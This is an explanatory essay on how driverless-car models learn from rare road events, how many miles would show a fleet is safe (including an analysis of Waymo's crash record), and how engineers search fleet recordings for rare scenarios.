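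Liu and Feng's theorem depends only on ρ, the total share of critical examples, so it would apply equally to a single kind of rare event. They conclude that the shape of the tail is not the essential difficulty. Shape does matter for Koopman's problem, where the number of kinds of rare event determines how many remain after each fix.

The theorem's assumption about the size of the changes is most plausible at the start of training, when the parameters are random. Once the model predicts ordinary driving well, that data should cause only small corrections, so the noise should fade. Two researchers at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, have given a reason why it may not.

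### An exponent for learning from the tail

Road scenes often allow more than one correct action. A driver can pass a parked lorry now or wait for the oncoming car, but a recording shows only one choice. A model that gives each a 50% chance may be exactly right, yet training on each recording still shifts its predictions towards the recorded choice. These shifts cancel out on average but not at each training step, and common scenes keep producing them however well the model has learned.

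Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, work out how this noise affects a rare kind of example with probability p. Over T training steps, the useful pushes from the rare kind add up to about p × T. The random pushes from common examples partly cancel, so they grow only with the square root of T, to about √(T/d), where d is the number of dimensions in the model's input. The model learns the rare kind once the useful part is at least as large as the noise, which requires

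T ≥ 1 / (d × p²), up to a constant factor.

The square makes this slow. If d is 1,000 and the kind turns up once in a million examples, the model needs about a billion examples, which include the rare kind about 1,000 times. For a kind ten times rarer, it needs 100 billion examples, which include that kind 10,000 times. The model therefore has to see a rarer kind more times, and it also has to go through more examples for each appearance.

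Combining this with Zipf's law gives the rate at which the error falls. If the kinds follow Zipf's law with exponent b, the probability of meeting a kind that the model has not yet learned shrinks in proportion to T^(−a), where

a = (b − 1) / 2b.

For b = 1.25, the exponent a is 0.25 / 2.5, or 0.1. In their main essay, *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) calculate how much more data training would then need. Cutting the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) 10,000-fold, from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶, would take 10,000¹⁰, or 10⁴⁰, times as much data. The arithmetic is correct, and no fleet could ever collect that much, since Americans drive only about three trillion miles a year.

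However, the figure is extremely sensitive to b. The table shows the data needed for different values of b, both under the Mobileye formula and for a hypothetical learner that masters each kind the first time it appears.

| Zipf exponent b | To halve the error, Mobileye formula | To halve it, one sighting enough | To cut it 10,000-fold, Mobileye formula | To cut it 10,000-fold, one sighting enough |
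|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1,024 times the data | 32 times | 10⁴⁰ times | 10²⁰ times |
| 1.5 | 64 times | 8 times | 10²⁴ times | 10¹² times |
| 2 | 16 times | 4 times | 10¹⁶ times | 10⁸ times |
| 3 | 8 times | 2.8 times | 10¹² times | 10⁶ times |

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that b = 1.25 gives an exponent close to those they cite for large models. But a match with one chosen value of b is weak evidence for the mechanism, because other values would have matched other exponents.

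The proof in the companion essay also assumes a very simple case. The network has a single hidden layer and learns from one example at a time, although the essay says that larger batches behave similarly. Ninety per cent of the examples belong to one common type, with two labels that are equally likely to be correct. The remaining 10% are rare examples that follow Zipf's law, each with its own fixed label. These labels can be arbitrary, so learning the label of one rare example doesn't help the network with any other. The essay conjectures that deeper networks would do even worse.

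The companion essay overstates the result by calling it an information-theoretic limit. In its example, a program that stored every rare case and looked it up later would need to see each one only once, because the labels never change. It would achieve the "one sighting" figures in the table. The extra factor of two in the formula comes from the standard training method, so a better method might remove it, but new kinds of case would still turn up slowly.

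Mobileye has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The authors recommend finding failures separately from fixing them, using an in-house tool called Meteor, and Mobileye's *Diagnosing the Long Tail* presents their essays as the scientific background to Meteor and another new product. They also preferred this general approach long before the new proof. *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016) described cases in which an end-to-end system needs exponentially more examples than one built from meaningful parts. This doesn't affect the algebra, but it is a reason to examine the choice of b and the arbitrary labels carefully. The authors say that end-to-end learning can still work and that several common practices, such as adding simulated rare events, reduce the noise.

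### Why rare cases may require memorising

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proves that when data have a long tail, a learner often has to memorise some examples to get close to the best possible accuracy. This is true even though textbooks warn that a model that memorises training examples may fail to pick up the general pattern.

Feldman's definition of memorisation compares how often a model gets an example right when it was trained with that example and when it was trained without it. If the model is right 95% of the time with the example and 10% without it, it has memorised the answer, because the rest of the data did not supply it.

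Suppose a dataset of n examples includes subgroups that appear exactly once. Some of these subgroups have a frequency of around 1/n, so the next n situations will probably include another member or two, and memorizing the example will help with those cases. Others are so rare that they may never appear again. A single example isn't enough to distinguish the two kinds. If the learner ignores all the single examples, it also loses the useful ones, whose subgroups together account for a substantial share of future cases when the data is long-tailed.

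Feldman gives an example with 50,000 kinds of item that follow Zipf's law with b = 1, and 50,000 samples. About 17% of the samples are the only example of their kind. If there are ten equally common labels, the best possible learner would still get about 15% of new items wrong, nearly all of them from kinds it had never seen. A learner that didn't memorise the single examples would have an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

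This makes it risky to shrink a driverless car's model to fit on the vehicle's computer. Feldman's theory explains why compressing a model can reduce accuracy more on rare subgroups than on common ones, so a compressed model may stay accurate on average while handling some rare cases worse. Memorising also makes mistakes in the data more damaging. If the only recorded encounter with a wrong-way driver shows a human making a poor decision, the model has no other example to correct it with. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) lists a low rate of wrong labels among the assumptions behind Feldman's result.

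The theory also assumes that a learner often can't predict the right answer for a subgroup until it has seen an example from that subgroup. This is close to the Mobileye proof's assumption of arbitrary labels, and people who favour scaling think it doesn't hold for driving.

### The case for scaling

They reply that skills transfer between cases, so a model doesn't have to learn each kind separately. Human drivers show this is possible in principle. Liu and Feng note that people typically learn to drive with less than 100 hours of training, though learners also bring years of experience with moving objects and other people.

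A change to the first example shows how much transfer could help. Suppose the 10,000 kinds of event are all the combinations of 100 unusual objects with 100 unusual settings. Each combination still occurs once in a billion miles, but each object and each setting occurs once every 10 million miles. After 60 million miles, or 15 weeks, the fleet would probably have encountered every object and every setting. A model that could combine them perfectly would then be ready for all 10,000 kinds, though the fleet would have encountered only about 6% of them.

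Some evidence suggests that driving models can do this. In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) used about 4 million recordings of human driving from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, sorted into 23 types of scenario. They removed two types from the training data: steering around an obstacle on a highway, and waiting to turn. A model trained on 50,000 recordings did worse on these two types than on similar ones it had seen. With 2 million recordings, the gap narrowed sharply, and the model did better on the highway obstacles than on some types it had trained on. It had apparently combined what it learned from fast driving and from steering around obstacles at low speed.

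The test measured how far the model's planned path was from the human driver's, so it doesn't show whether the car would have been safe. Both missing types were also combinations of skills that were plentiful in the data, and combining familiar skills can give the wrong answer. The Cruise car in San Francisco could pull over after a collision, but it should have stayed still because a person was underneath it. Similarly, in the cyclone experiments, FourCastNet learned something about the strongest storms from those in other oceans, but not from weaker storms.

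*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) builds on Feldman's result and suggests that a model can combine rare examples it has memorised to handle combinations it hasn't seen. If so, memorising one example of a flooded road could help it handle many situations that involve floods.

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo, 2025) reports another kind of transfer. The researchers trained models to predict the movements of other road users and left out the Waymo car. The models could still predict the Waymo car's driving reasonably well, and ten miles of observing other road users helped as much as two to three miles of recordings that included the Waymo car. A car passes many other road users on each trip, so this greatly increases the supply of examples. However, all the data came from Waymo's vehicles and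 sensors, and the researchers did not test whether rare manoeuvres transfer as well as common ones.

### What the driving studies measured

Recent studies of driving models found that error falls faster than the Mobileye essays assume. Zheng and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.188 for the error in the planned path. At that exponent, halving the error takes about 40 times as much data, compared with 1,024 times at an exponent of 0.1. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained models at NVIDIA on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving and found an exponent of about 0.4.

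That figure of 0.4 is less encouraging than it looks, because it applies only to the part of the error that more data can remove. Cutting the error by another 5% would take an estimated 273,000 more hours of driving. The fitted curve implies that even unlimited data would remove only about 7% of the remaining error. The forecasts also tended to be optimistic. In one check, the curve predicted that the model would reach a certain accuracy with 4,793 hours of data, but the model needed 8,192.

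But the floor was partly due to the model's size. When Naumann and colleagues used a larger network to process the images, it matched the small model's best result with about 3,000 hours of data, 63% less than the small model needed. For lane changes, which made up 3% of the data, it needed 78% less. Scaling usually means enlarging the model along with the data, so an experiment that holds the model fixed underestimates the gains from scaling.

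Baniodeh and colleagues did enlarge both, using 447,000 hours of driving, and also found that the loss was levelling off. They could not tell whether this was because their data was limited or because driving is unpredictable. If two choices are equally good, no model can predict which one a driver will make, and a wrong guess does no harm. This is a further problem with the figure of 10⁴⁰, which rests on the assumptions that the loss can fall towards zero and that safety requires it to.

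Tests in which the model controls a simulated car are more relevant to safety, but their results conflict. Baniodeh and colleagues found that failures kept falling as they used more computing power for training. They counted a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. In Naumann and colleagues' simulator, improvement stopped at 256 hours of training data, with the car leaving the road about once per kilometre on two quiet stretches of highway. Zheng and colleagues' safety scores improved quickly at first, then more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 recordings.

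Naumann and colleagues attribute part of their plateau to small errors that build up. Recordings of good drivers rarely show a car drifting out of its lane, so a model trained to copy them has few examples of how to recover when it drifts, and more recordings of good driving add few. Waymo's better result may also be partly due to its test, which gave the model tidy descriptions of the road and its users instead of simulated camera images. All three studies average over their test scenarios, so their results reflect typical failures more than rare ones.

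Engineers can also get more information out of each recording. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) trains a model to predict how the scene will change as well as how the car should move, and reports that this increases the benefit of additional data. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* found that models that reason in words generalised to long-tail scenes only to a limited degree, although some researchers hope such models will transfer skills better.

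Another experiment by Zheng and colleagues suggests that transfer has limits. They kept the total at 2 million recordings but included more from two types of scenario that the model handled badly. One type was moving from a side road onto the main road of a highway. Increasing the number of these recordings from 643 to 2,569 cut the model's error on this type by 23%. Their overall curve predicts almost exactly the same improvement, averaged across all types, from quadrupling the whole dataset, which would take another 6 million recordings. If that average applies to this type, about 1,900 well-chosen recordings were as useful as 6 million ordinary ones, and the model had learned little about this type from the other 22.

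## How many miles would show that a driverless car is safe?

Recorded miles help to train a model and also provide evidence of how safe the car is. A fleet that drives far enough without a fatal crash is probably safe, and researchers can use statistics to calculate the distance required.

Suppose a fleet's fatal crashes happen at random, independently of each other, at an average rate of λ per mile. Over m miles the expected number is λm, and the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly k crashes:

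P(k) = (λm)^k × e^(−λm) / k!

The probability of no fatal crash in m miles is therefore e^(−λm). A dangerous fleet can avoid fatal crashes by luck, but this becomes less likely the more it drives. The probability falls to 5% when λm equals ln 20, or about 3. So a fleet with a true rate above 3/m has less than a 5% chance of driving m miles without a fatal crash. If a fleet does drive m miles without one, statisticians call 3/m the 95% upper bound on its rate.

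*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from the research institute RAND, uses an almost identical formula. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. A driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (2.996 / 0.0000000109) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

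The distance required depends on how confident one wants to be that a good result was not luck. At 99% confidence it is about 420 million miles, and at 50%, which Kalra and Paddock note that carmakers sometimes accept for components, it is about 64 million. The confidence level is not the probability that the car is safe, which also depends on what was known about the car before the test.

### Measuring the rate or proving an improvement

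The 275 million miles are a minimum, because they are enough only if no one dies. Measuring the death rate to within 20% with 95% confidence requires about 96 deaths, or (1.96 / 0.2)². At the human death rate, the 100 cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that number, which would take 400 years.

Proving that the fleet is safer than human drivers can take even longer. If its true death rate is 20% below the human rate, the fleet would need to drive 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of proving that it is safer, and 11 billion miles for an 80% chance. If its rate is only 5% lower, an 80% chance requires 215 billion miles, which would take the fleet nearly 10,000 years. The distance grows this quickly because halving the gap between two rates roughly quadruples the miles needed to detect it.

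Large improvements are much easier to prove. If a fleet drove 578 million miles with no more than two deaths, that would show with 95% confidence that its death rate was lower than that of human drivers. A fleet whose true death rate was a fifth of the human rate would have about an 87% chance of achieving this result.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove a car's safety by test-driving it before release. Their formulas are still valid, but fleets are now larger than the one in their example. Waymo's mileage in four metropolitan areas rose from 170.7 million at the end of 2025 to about 263 million six months later. The company gathered most of this evidence while carrying paying passengers, so the public shared the risk of the test.

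### Waymo's fatal crashes

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. That is close to RAND's figure of 275 million miles, but RAND's figure assumes no fatal crashes, and Waymo's record includes some.

Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026) counts three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars by late August, none of them considered Waymo's fault. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* describes the first, in San Francisco on January 19, 2025, when a human driver caused a crash in which an empty Waymo car was hit from behind. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of another Waymo car and fell into the road, where a passing car hit the rider and drove off. *Data*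 (2026), an Arizona news report, found no other death in the federal crash records from June 2025 to May 2026. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports the third crash, in Dallas in August 2026, when a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw the person against a Waymo car.

The count through June is therefore two. When k is above zero, the upper bound is the crash rate at which k or fewer crashes would have a 5% probability. The table gives this bound for 271.3 million miles and the distance a fleet would need to drive to bring it below each of two human benchmarks.

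| Fatal crashes | Upper bound per 100 million miles | Miles to show a rate below 1.09 | Miles to show a rate below 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 578 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 2.86 | 711 million | 352 million |

Waymo's record of two fatal crashes gives an observed rate of 0.74 per 100 million miles, but it is also consistent with a true rate as high as 2.32.

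The RAND figure of 1.09 is a poor benchmark for Waymo because it counts deaths rather than fatal crashes, includes freeways and covers the whole country. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, reports that human drivers in Waymo's areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion non-freeway miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has driven. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, so the evidence for an improvement falls just short of the usual 5% standard.

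Even that comparison may be too favourable to Waymo. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied were on roads with limits of 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Slower streets tend to have fewer deaths, so people driving Waymo's routes might also have done better than 2.2. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

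### Serious injuries

Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so it takes fewer miles to measure their rate. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, a difference of 55 crashes. This implies about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Allowing for chance, the upper bound for three crashes is 7.75, which would still be a reduction of about 87%.

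The three serious-injury crashes should include the two fatal ones, since Waymo's definition covers deaths. If they do, the reduction is much larger for serious injuries than for deaths, which number two against about six. These numbers are too small to show that the difference is real, but they are a reason not to assume that deaths have also fallen by 95%.

Waymo calculates the human benchmark from police-reported crashes and the miles people drive in the same counties. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This weighting matters because human drivers' rate of serious crashes is about four times as high in the San Francisco benchmark as in the Phoenix one.

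The benchmark counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. Waymo counts every crash that involves one of its cars, regardless of fault, so it has to count human drivers' vehicles the same way.

Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' crashes with any injury go unreported to the police, and raises the human benchmark to allow for them. Without this adjustment, its reported 82% reduction in these crashes would be about 74%. The 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes includes no such adjustment.

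The omission of freeways is more important. Waymo says it has driven too few miles on them for a separate comparison, so its headline result is no evidence of how safe its cars are on freeways, where California banned them in November 2026.

### Objections to the comparison

Waymo employees did most of this work, but independent studies have found similar results. Teoh and colleagues read the companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, 68% below human drivers' rate. Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan, said in Waymo (2026) that the consistency of the company's results across cities supports its conclusions.

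The crash reports come from the companies, however, and can leave out important facts. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to judge the reports in a similar way. It classified 7.5% of the crashes with injuries as not worth reporting to the police because the written account never mentioned the injury. (Federal records list injuries in a separate field.)

Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because a robotaxi on its way to a passenger has nobody inside to injure. About half of the Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' sample were empty. Jang compared driverless cars from all companies with human-driven ones and found that 28% of the driverless cars' more serious crashes injured someone, against 66% for human drivers. Among driverless cars with passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference. Waymo replies that its cars'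 airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated also fell by 82%. Having fewer people in crashes is a real benefit too, although Teoh and colleagues point out that extra traffic from empty robotaxis could reduce or reverse it.

The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so it is suitable for estimating the effect of replacing today's drivers, but a driverless car could beat it and still do worse than a sober, attentive person. In *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, Zipper (2026) answers that we don't know. This is plainly true for companies other than Waymo, because most publish little or no mileage. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo note that the federal crash reports don't include the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

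Waymo's comparison with human drivers includes only crashes in which something touches the Waymo car, because police data on human-driven vehicles follow the same rule. This keeps the comparison consistent, but it leaves out crashes between other vehicles as they try to get around a stopped robotaxi, which is one of the main ways a stationary robotaxi can cause harm. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo car that was not approved for freeways onto US 101, where it stopped in a lane just past an entrance ramp. A driver trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026).

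Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. Most of Waymo's own apparent mistakes involved stopping in a bad place or for too long. In Scottsdale, Arizona, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo car. The car ran over the teenager's foot, without breaking it, and stayed on it for more than eight minutes.

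### A strong record with recurring failures

Waymo's cars can have a much better injury record than human drivers and still keep entering closed freeway lanes. The company's recalls in June and November 2026 list 24 such incidents in work zones and closed lanes, with no reported injuries. If each had carried a one-in-500 chance of killing a road worker, there would still have been about a 95% chance of no deaths. Ordinary junctions account for nearly half of the injury crashes that Waymo avoids. By Waymo's count, human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions over the distance its cars drove, while its cars had 15.

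The Poisson bound also applies to a single kind of situation if we count encounters instead of miles. If a situation arises once in a million miles, the fleet's 271 million miles contain about 271 encounters. If none of them hurt anyone, the 95% upper bound on the risk of injury is 3/271, or about 1.1% per encounter. That would be an alarming risk for a car passing a school bus, and 271 million miles are too few to rule it out.

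A regulator may act before anyone is hurt, because a car that drives between cones towards a road crew has shown that it can fail there, whatever its average injury rate. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had this kind of evidence when it imposed the freeway ban.

### New software, new cities and shared failures

These calculations assume that the risk stays the same as the miles accumulate, but Waymo's total combines miles from every version of its software. The August 2025 update that made cars pass school buses shows that a new version can be worse in one situation while the average hardly changes.

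If only the current version's miles counted and the company replaced it every six weeks, each version would cover 24 million miles at four million miles a week. Even if nobody died, the upper bound on the death rate would be 12.5 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human benchmark of 2.2. A comparison based on serious injuries would take much less time. Human drivers have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so about 14 million miles without one, or less than four weeks of driving, would show that the new version was better than human drivers on average.

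Waymo defends combining the versions by arguing that separate totals would be too small and that safety researchers commonly pool different systems. Studies of automatic emergency braking, for example, combine several manufacturers' products. Recent versions also carry more weight because the fleet is growing. But Waymo assesses the safety of a new release separately, through tests before the release.

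Between counting all the old miles and counting none, there is a compromise. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, adapts a method that insurers use for customers with short records. It gives each city's own record a weight, Z, and fills in the rest from the average of all cities:

estimate = Z × own record + (1 − Z) × overall average.

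The calculation uses logarithms of the crash rates. Z, the weight given to a city's own record, rises towards 1 as that record grows. Using 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles, Jang found weights between 0.12 and 0.46, so more than half of each estimate came from data elsewhere, even in cities where Waymo was well established. The model treats software versions in a similar way. Using data from elsewhere makes estimates steadier, but it depends on the old and new conditions being alike.

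Cities can differ in ways that no weighting can correct. Waymo says that the cities in its safety data have no appreciable snowfall, yet it plans to open in Denver by the end of 2026. Results from Atlanta are more encouraging, since Waymo's cars there had significantly fewer injury and airbag crashes than human drivers. They also had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about two over that distance, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time.

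The Poisson formula also requires crashes to be independent, but one closure or power cut can affect many cars running the same software. Suppose a disaster strikes a city once every 20 years on average, and stalled robotaxis would then block ambulances and cause ten deaths. Four years of service would have about an 80% chance of including no such disaster. The fleet could drive a billion miles in that time without causing any such deaths, but those miles would provide no evidence about the disaster. Adding cars wouldn't help, because the chance of observing the disaster depends on years of service, not miles driven.

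### What evidence from before the road test can add

Aviation engineers faced the same problem long before driverless cars. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing could not establish the low failure rates required in aviation. Showing that a program fails less than once in a billion hours takes about a billion hours of testing or more, which is over 114,000 years on one machine.

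Engineers can reduce the testing that hardware needs by combining parts. If two independent parts each fail once in 10,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 100 million hours. But software faults are mostly design mistakes, so identical copies fail together. Separately written programs can also fail on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli pointed out that proving that the programs fail independently would take as much testing as proving the whole system reliable.

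Road safety sets an easier target. At 25 mph, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death every 3.7 million hours, some 270 times as frequent as one every billion hours. A large fleet can therefore come close to measuring its death rate. But the objection still applies to any claim about failures much rarer than those the fleet has driven long enough to encounter.

Evidence from before the road test, such as simulations, track tests and design reviews, can reduce the number of miles needed. Ordinary Bayesian statistics combines this evidence with the road results by starting with a probability for every possible crash rate, but nobody can justify so detailed a belief. Conservative Bayesian inference requires a much less detailed one and fills in the rest in the way least favourable to the car. Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues applied this method to driverless cars in *Assessing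 Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020).

Suppose the earlier evidence justifies a probability θ that the car's death rate is no higher than a very low value, ε. The highest acceptable rate is p. The least favourable assumption is that a good car has a rate of exactly ε, and that a bad one has a rate only just above p, which makes it hardest to detect. After m miles without a death, the probability that the car is acceptable is then at least

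θe^(−εm) / (θe^(−εm) + (1 − θ)e^(−pm)).

If p is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, ε is a hundredth of that and θ is 90%, the probability reaches 95% after about 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND distance. If θ is only 10%, reaching 95% takes about 476 million miles. Earlier evidence therefore shortens the test only if it is strong, and someone has to judge its strength.

Just two fatal crashes in Waymo's 271.3 million miles would reduce the 90% starting probability in this example to less than 2%. This mainly shows that the starting belief was unreasonable. Other drivers run into careful cars, so no car could reduce its involvement in fatal crashes a hundredfold just by driving well. Counting only deaths that the car caused would avoid this problem, but the human benchmark would then also have to account for fault.

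The same method lets engineers use the old version's record as evidence about a new version of the software, provided they have good reason to think the update did no harm. After the school bus update, they could hardly put the probability of that at 100%.

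## How are rare cases found in recorded driving?

Fleets also record their driving, and engineers can search the recordings for rare cases to use in training and testing new software. Zheng and colleagues' experiment suggested that a small number of well-chosen recordings can be as useful as millions of ordinary ones, but engineers first have to find them.

The search usually follows a fixed sequence. Something triggers the car to save a recording. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text, describes the recording, and a database indexes it. Engineers then search the database for scenes that resemble a known failure. After people check the results, the engineers retrain the driving model on them and run regression tests before release.

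### Saving, describing and indexing

A large fleet records too much to keep. Mobileye receives daily uploads from more than 8 million vehicles. If each drove for an hour a day and sent all its video, a single day would produce over 900 years of footage. *SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026) calls large-scale collection from customers' cars infeasible without filters that can recognise the wanted objects and scenes. A car might save footage when it brakes hard, when the driver takes over from the software, or when a small model on the car detects something on a list, such as an animal. Researchers cannot later search footage that the car has discarded.

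For each saved clip, Mobileye's vision-language model writes a description of about 120 words and scores the clip for visibility, rarity and complexity. The index also stores numerical features for the whole clip, single frames and single objects. Engineers can therefore search by words, score or similarity.

Engineers used to write a rule for each kind of event, for example "a pedestrian within five metres of a car travelling faster than 30 mph". *SMc2f* (2026), a method for searching driving logs, describes a rapid shift from such rules to searches in ordinary language. A rule gives exact results, but only for events an engineer can define by measurable quantities, so it's hard to write one for a person carrying a disco ball.

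### Three signals that a clip is valuable

One signal is statistical rarity. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, used a language model to extract the elements of each scene from its description, then gave each element the score

r = log((N + α) / (n + α)),

where N is the number of images, n is the number that contain the element, and α is a small constant that limits extreme values. In a collection of 200,000 images, an element that appears in 20 of them scores about 9.2, and one that appears in 20,000 scores about 2.3. An image's score is the sum over its elements, with a correction so that a long list of ordinary objects doesn't add up to a high score. Mao and colleagues took the top 1.25%, about 2,500 images, and people reduced these to 1,000.

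Ships and geese were among the rarest elements, so a ship on a river beside the road could get a high score without affecting the driving. Adding up the elements' scores also misses rare combinations of common things. A person with a hand on a stop sign's pole would score as an ordinary pedestrian plus an ordinary stop sign.

Model error is the difference between a model's prediction and what the recording shows. High error is a direct sign of what the model has yet to learn, but it can also result from a wrongly labelled scene or from a human driver making one of several equally good choices. Error can also be low when something went badly wrong. In a driverless car, the software chose the recorded path, so comparing its choice with the recording would show almost no error even if the car drove between cones into a closed lane.

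Waymo uses a separate group of models, called the Critic, to analyse its driving logs, pick out problematic scenarios and build test sets from them. According to an August 2026 account by Waymo, the Critic evaluates safety, compliance with traffic law and braking comfort.

Physical danger is often measured as time to collision, the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car 20 metres behind another and gaining on it at 5 metres per second has four seconds. But if a car follows two metres behind another at the same speed, the gap isn't closing and the time to collision is infinite. A child hidden behind a parked van has no measured time to collision. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening*, add that such measures consider vehicles in pairs and rely on fixed thresholds, so they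 can miss danger that develops among several road users.

More detailed formulas map the risk around each vehicle, but calculating them frame by frame for a large archive takes too much computing. Xiong and colleagues instead trained a model to predict the result of such a formula from a short stretch of movement. On one dataset it reached an AUC of 0.792, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen dangerous scene above a randomly chosen safe one about 79% of the time. That is useful when dangerous scenes are fairly common, but in an archive with 100,000 safe scenes, a dangerous scene would rank below about 21,000 of them on average.

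### How nuReasoning chose its clips

The selection of *nuReasoning* shows how such signals work together. The driverless-car company Motional built the dataset with the University of California, Los Angeles. Kannan (2026), in *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning*, reports that the dataset's 20,000 clips total 105 hours, selected from 10,000 hours of human driving logs. That is about 1% of the driving, compared with the 0.03% that Xu and colleagues kept from Waymo's logs, so the two teams evidently used different cutoffs for what counts as rare.

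Motional's engineers first filtered the logs and cut them into more than 100,000 30-second candidate clips. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then examined one front-camera image per second from each clip. It was instructed to describe the scene, summarise what the car did, list anything unusual and decide whether each unusual thing had changed the car's behaviour. Finally, it gave each clip a score from 1 to 10.

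| Score | What the clip shows | Share of final clips |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Normal driving | None |
| 3–4 | Something unusual that doesn't affect the car's behaviour | None |
| 5–6 | A clear response, such as yielding or slowing down, without a near-conflict | 81.3% |
| 7–8 | Raised risk that the car has to manage, for example by braking hard | 18.3% |
| 9–10 | An extremely rare event with an imminent collision or a highly unusual hazard | 0.4% |

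Experts reviewed every clip that scored 5 or higher and confirmed 81.72% of them as valid long-tail scenarios. They also marked the moment when the driver had to make a decision, and each final clip runs from ten seconds before that moment to ten seconds after. Only about 80 of the 20,000 clips are in the top band, so even a long-tail dataset has few examples of the most dangerous scenarios.

The 81.72% is the share of the model's selected clips that the experts confirmed. *nuReasoning* doesn't report how many valuable clips the model rejected, because the experts didn't review anything that scored below 5. Judging by the confirmation rate, at least 75,000 clips fell below that score. If one in a hundred of those was valuable, about 750 good examples were lost.

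Some of the losses follow from the scoring rule, which counts a hazard only if the car responded to it. The rule suits logs of human driving, since an attentive person usually reacts to danger. Applied to a driverless fleet, it would discard some of the worst failures. The Waymo cars in Phoenix that drove past the closure signs on freeway ramps did not respond to them, so their clips might have scored 3 or 4.

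### How well can a search find a rare object?

Measuring what a search misses requires knowing everything in the archive. Embacher and colleagues, most of them at Mercedes-Benz, combined 423,798 images from 11 public driving datasets and had people inspect every one for 90 rare classes of object and scene. The work took more than a minute per image, or over 7,000 hours across eight months. Each of the 30 rarest classes appears in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 images set aside for training and validation, and some appear in fewer than 50.

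The task is to rank the remaining images by how well they match a query, which is either a few phrases or five example pictures. Most of the systems tested convert the query and each image into features, a and b, and compare them by cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|).

The result is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common.

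Embacher and colleagues score each ranking by average precision. At each relevant image in the list, they calculate the share of results so far that are relevant, then average those shares. If an archive has two relevant images and the search ranks them first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 75%. With text queries, the best system without extra training, NARADIO, averaged 14.27% over the 90 classes. The best average with example pictures was 8.31%.

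An average precision of 14% is roughly what a search would score if one result in seven was relevant all the way down the list. For a class that appears in one image in 1,400, that would still be 200 times better than picking images at random, although the systems generally did worse on the rarer classes. People can use such a list if they check it, but a program trained on the unchecked results would learn mostly from the wrong images.

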